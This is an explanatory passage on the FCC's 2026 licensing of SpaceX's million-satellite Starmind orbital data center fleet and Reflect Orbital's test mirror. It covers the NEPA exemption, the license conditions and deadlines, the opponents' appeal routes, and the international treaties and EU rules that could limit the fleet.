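The FCC promised to consider the existing state of the environment when it does study a project. That would help only if the fleets went up one after another. If the FCC approved all five before any had launched, it could compare each with today's nearly empty dawn-dusk orbits, and nobody would examine the ring they would form together.

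### The vote of 30 September

The FCC settled its new environmental rules before it ruled on SpaceX's application. It had proposed them in *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules*, adopted in August 2025. SpaceX quoted the proposal in March 2026, when it was still undecided. That month, the lawyers Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026) argued the environmental side in *NEPA and SpaceX Orbital Data Centers*, a comment on the application.

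On 30 September 2026 the commissioners voted to exempt space activities from NEPA reviews (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). The draft before them classed the launch, deployment and operation of satellites as outside NEPA, which goes further than the 1986 exclusion because it also closes the petition route. SatNews reported in *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) that the commissioners also opened up 1,000 megahertz of radio spectrum that day.

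A senior FCC official told Pirate Wires anonymously that opponents of the new constellations "want to trap that entire economy under multi-year environmental review". The official said the new rules were meant to stop that and speed up satellite internet, orbital data centers and space mirrors.

Environmental reviews have often taken many years, but in 2023 Congress normally limited full impact statements to two years and assessments to one. A study begun when the petitioners asked for it could have been finished by mid-2028. SpaceX hopes to launch before then, so a pause would have delayed it, but not by much for a fleet it has until 2040 to complete.

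The FCC also justified the rules by their savings, citing an industry estimate that mobile phone companies would otherwise spend more than $2.2 billion on compliance over ten years. That estimate is about towers and doesn't show what satellite reviews would cost, since satellite companies have hardly ever had to do them. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*, also presented the vote mainly as a change for wireless companies.

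### One mirror

The FCC had already shown how it would treat concerns about the night sky when it licensed Reflect Orbital's test mirror, Earendil-1. Its *Order and Authorization* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day after the petition. The American Astronomical Society had formally asked the agency to deny the license, but the FCC held that optical astronomy was outside its review and that none of the objections justified refusing the license or adding conditions.

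The license has many conditions, but nearly all of them are about radio. Earendil-1 has to stop transmitting when it passes too close to the line of sight between certain ground stations and several named research satellites. Ground stations can't use one of its command frequencies during NASA's Artemis missions while the Orion crew capsule is above their horizon. The FCC did nothing to protect telescopes from the mirror's light.

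Reflect Orbital told the FCC that it can steer the mirror so that the reflected light is visible only in the target area. The FCC stressed that it was approving a single demonstration satellite, which it said would advance American leadership in space. The license lasts two years from the start of operations, and the company has until July 2032 to launch. The company would need new permission for the other 49,999 mirrors, but unless the FCC changes its view of its powers, the agency would have no more reason to consider their brightness than it had for the first.

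### What SpaceX received

The Starmind license allows SpaceX to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. It lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working.

Here too, most of the known conditions are about radio. SpaceX can use two bands, 18.8–19.3 and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz, only as a backup for controlling its satellites. It has to coordinate with other companies that use those bands, accept any interference from them, and stop transmitting if it disrupts their service.

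AiSeek reported that the debris plan for satellites above 600 km is still to come and that the FCC has deferred the request for higher disposal orbits. SpaceX therefore has permission to launch a fleet without a settled plan for removing much of it from orbit. The two pending decisions are also the FCC's best remaining chances to add limits, because debris is the only environmental issue it still accepts as its responsibility.

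SpaceX has to report to the FCC every January and July. The reports must say how many satellites SpaceX has deployed, how many communicated with the Earth, and how many it has removed from service, according to Newsweek. Those counts would help outsiders estimate how much metal is burning up. The reports don't have to include brightness or any measurement of the atmosphere, so astronomers and atmospheric scientists would have to check SpaceX's promises on both.

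### Must SpaceX launch a million?

Press accounts differ on how binding the deadlines are. Neenan (2026) wrote in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX has to complete the constellation by November 2040. Newsweek wrote that the license doesn't specify whether SpaceX must launch all million satellites. Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* gives the full schedule, and CircleID gives the same years.

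The last column of the table shows how fast SpaceX would have to launch to just meet the schedule, assuming each satellite lasts five years.

| Deadline | Satellites deployed | Average launched per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 300,000, including replacements |

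The accounts are easier to reconcile if the deadlines are conditions for keeping the license rather than orders to launch. The FCC (2026) overhauled its general licensing rules on 22 July. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a company that misses the nine-year deadline in those rules loses the right to launch its remaining satellites. If the same penalty applies to Starmind, SpaceX could stop at 200,000 satellites and lose only the right to launch the rest.

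The early deadlines are loose enough that SpaceX could keep its rights to a million satellites until late 2035 with only one in orbit. Until recently, the FCC normally gave companies six years to launch half of a constellation and nine to finish it, but SpaceX has twelve and fourteen. Its milestones match those that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, adopted for large constellations in 2019.

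The end of the schedule looks unrealistic. If each Starship carried 75 satellites, the last two years would require about 4,000 launches a year, nearly 28 times as many as regulators now allow. The schedule also leaves SpaceX little time to learn from its first satellites, as it has promised to do. If SpaceX launched its first 100,000 satellites shortly before the 2035 deadline, it would have to launch 400,000 more before most of the first group had burned up.

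### Reactions and appeals

The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. It argued, as it had with the mirror, that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The Secure World Foundation, which doesn't oppose orbital data centers in principle, had asked for a technical review that included the atmosphere and the combined effect on the night sky.

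Earthjustice, which represents the petitioners, accused the FCC of failing to consider the environment, according to a Washington Post report that Grossman quotes. The FCC rejected the substance of the petition by approving SpaceX without the joint study or the pause in licensing, though it may still reply in writing.

Earthjustice said in July that the groups would sue if necessary, but they must first ask the FCC's commissioners to review the Starmind license. The order's number, DA 26-1273, shows that FCC staff issued it on the commissioners' behalf. Opponents normally have 30 days to request a review, which gives them until late December. The commissioners have no fixed deadline for answering, and SpaceX can usually keep using the license while the request is pending.

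The September exemption is easier to challenge, because the commissioners adopted it themselves. Opponents can go directly to an appeals court within 60 days of its official publication. A court challenge would also be the best test of the words "entirely outside", because judges now interpret such phrases for themselves. If the judges struck down the exemption, the 1986 exclusion would probably still cover satellites, but opponents could use the petition route again.

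Blue Origin and the other three applicants were still waiting for decisions when the FCC approved SpaceX's fleet. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, spoke approvingly of the "competitor constellations" when he announced the Starmind decision. On brightness and air pollution, the other companies can expect the same answer as SpaceX. Blue Origin's missing debris plan, which NASA complained about, is a more likely cause of delay.

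### What other countries can do

The fleet would affect people and satellites far beyond the United States. Boucher points out that some of SpaceX's first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones. Canada's RADARSAT Constellation, three radar satellites that monitor sea ice and ships, uses a dawn-dusk orbit at about 600 km.

The Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for what SpaceX does in space. The petitioners quote the treaty's declaration that the use of space is "the province of all mankind" and its ban on any country claiming part of space as its own. That ban doesn't clearly apply to a company that fills an orbit without claiming to own it.

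The treaty also requires countries to consider one another's interests and lets them ask for talks if they expect harmful interference. Canada could ask for such talks about its radar satellites. But the treaty has no court, and its clause on protecting the Earth's environment covers only the introduction of "extraterrestrial matter". Its drafters were thinking of things like microbes from other worlds, so aluminum from Earth probably doesn't count.

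The Liability Convention of 1972 covers physical damage. If part of an American satellite falls on a house abroad, the United States has to pay, even if it was not at fault. For damage in space, the country that suffers it has to prove fault. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris across its north in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. The convention provides no comparable claim for a brighter night sky. Damage to health from a thinner ozone layer might qualify, but no victim could trace it to a particular satellite.

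The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted 21 voluntary guidelines in 2019 on using space sustainably. Its scientific subcommittee has a five-year agenda item on large constellations and astronomy that runs until 2029. The committee works by consensus, so the United States can block any limit. The International Telecommunication Union has binding rules, but they cover radio, which SpaceX plans to use very little.

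The ozone treaties have more potential. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, which the United States has joined, countries agreed to act against human activities likely to harm the ozone layer. The convention sets no limits, so governments would have to negotiate one for satellites. They negotiated limits on refrigerants in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, before scientists had settled every question about the chemistry.

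The European Union could put pressure on SpaceX through the company's European customers. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would require satellite companies to calculate the environmental footprint of their missions and to limit light and radio pollution. As proposed, it would apply from 2030 and also cover foreign companies that sell space services in Europe. The US government has objected that it would burden American companies.

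Europe couldn't stop SpaceX from launching satellites to serve customers elsewhere. But Starmind depends on Starlink, which needs permission to operate in each country it serves. A government that wanted darker satellites could make them a condition of Starlink's access to its market, at the risk of losing the service.
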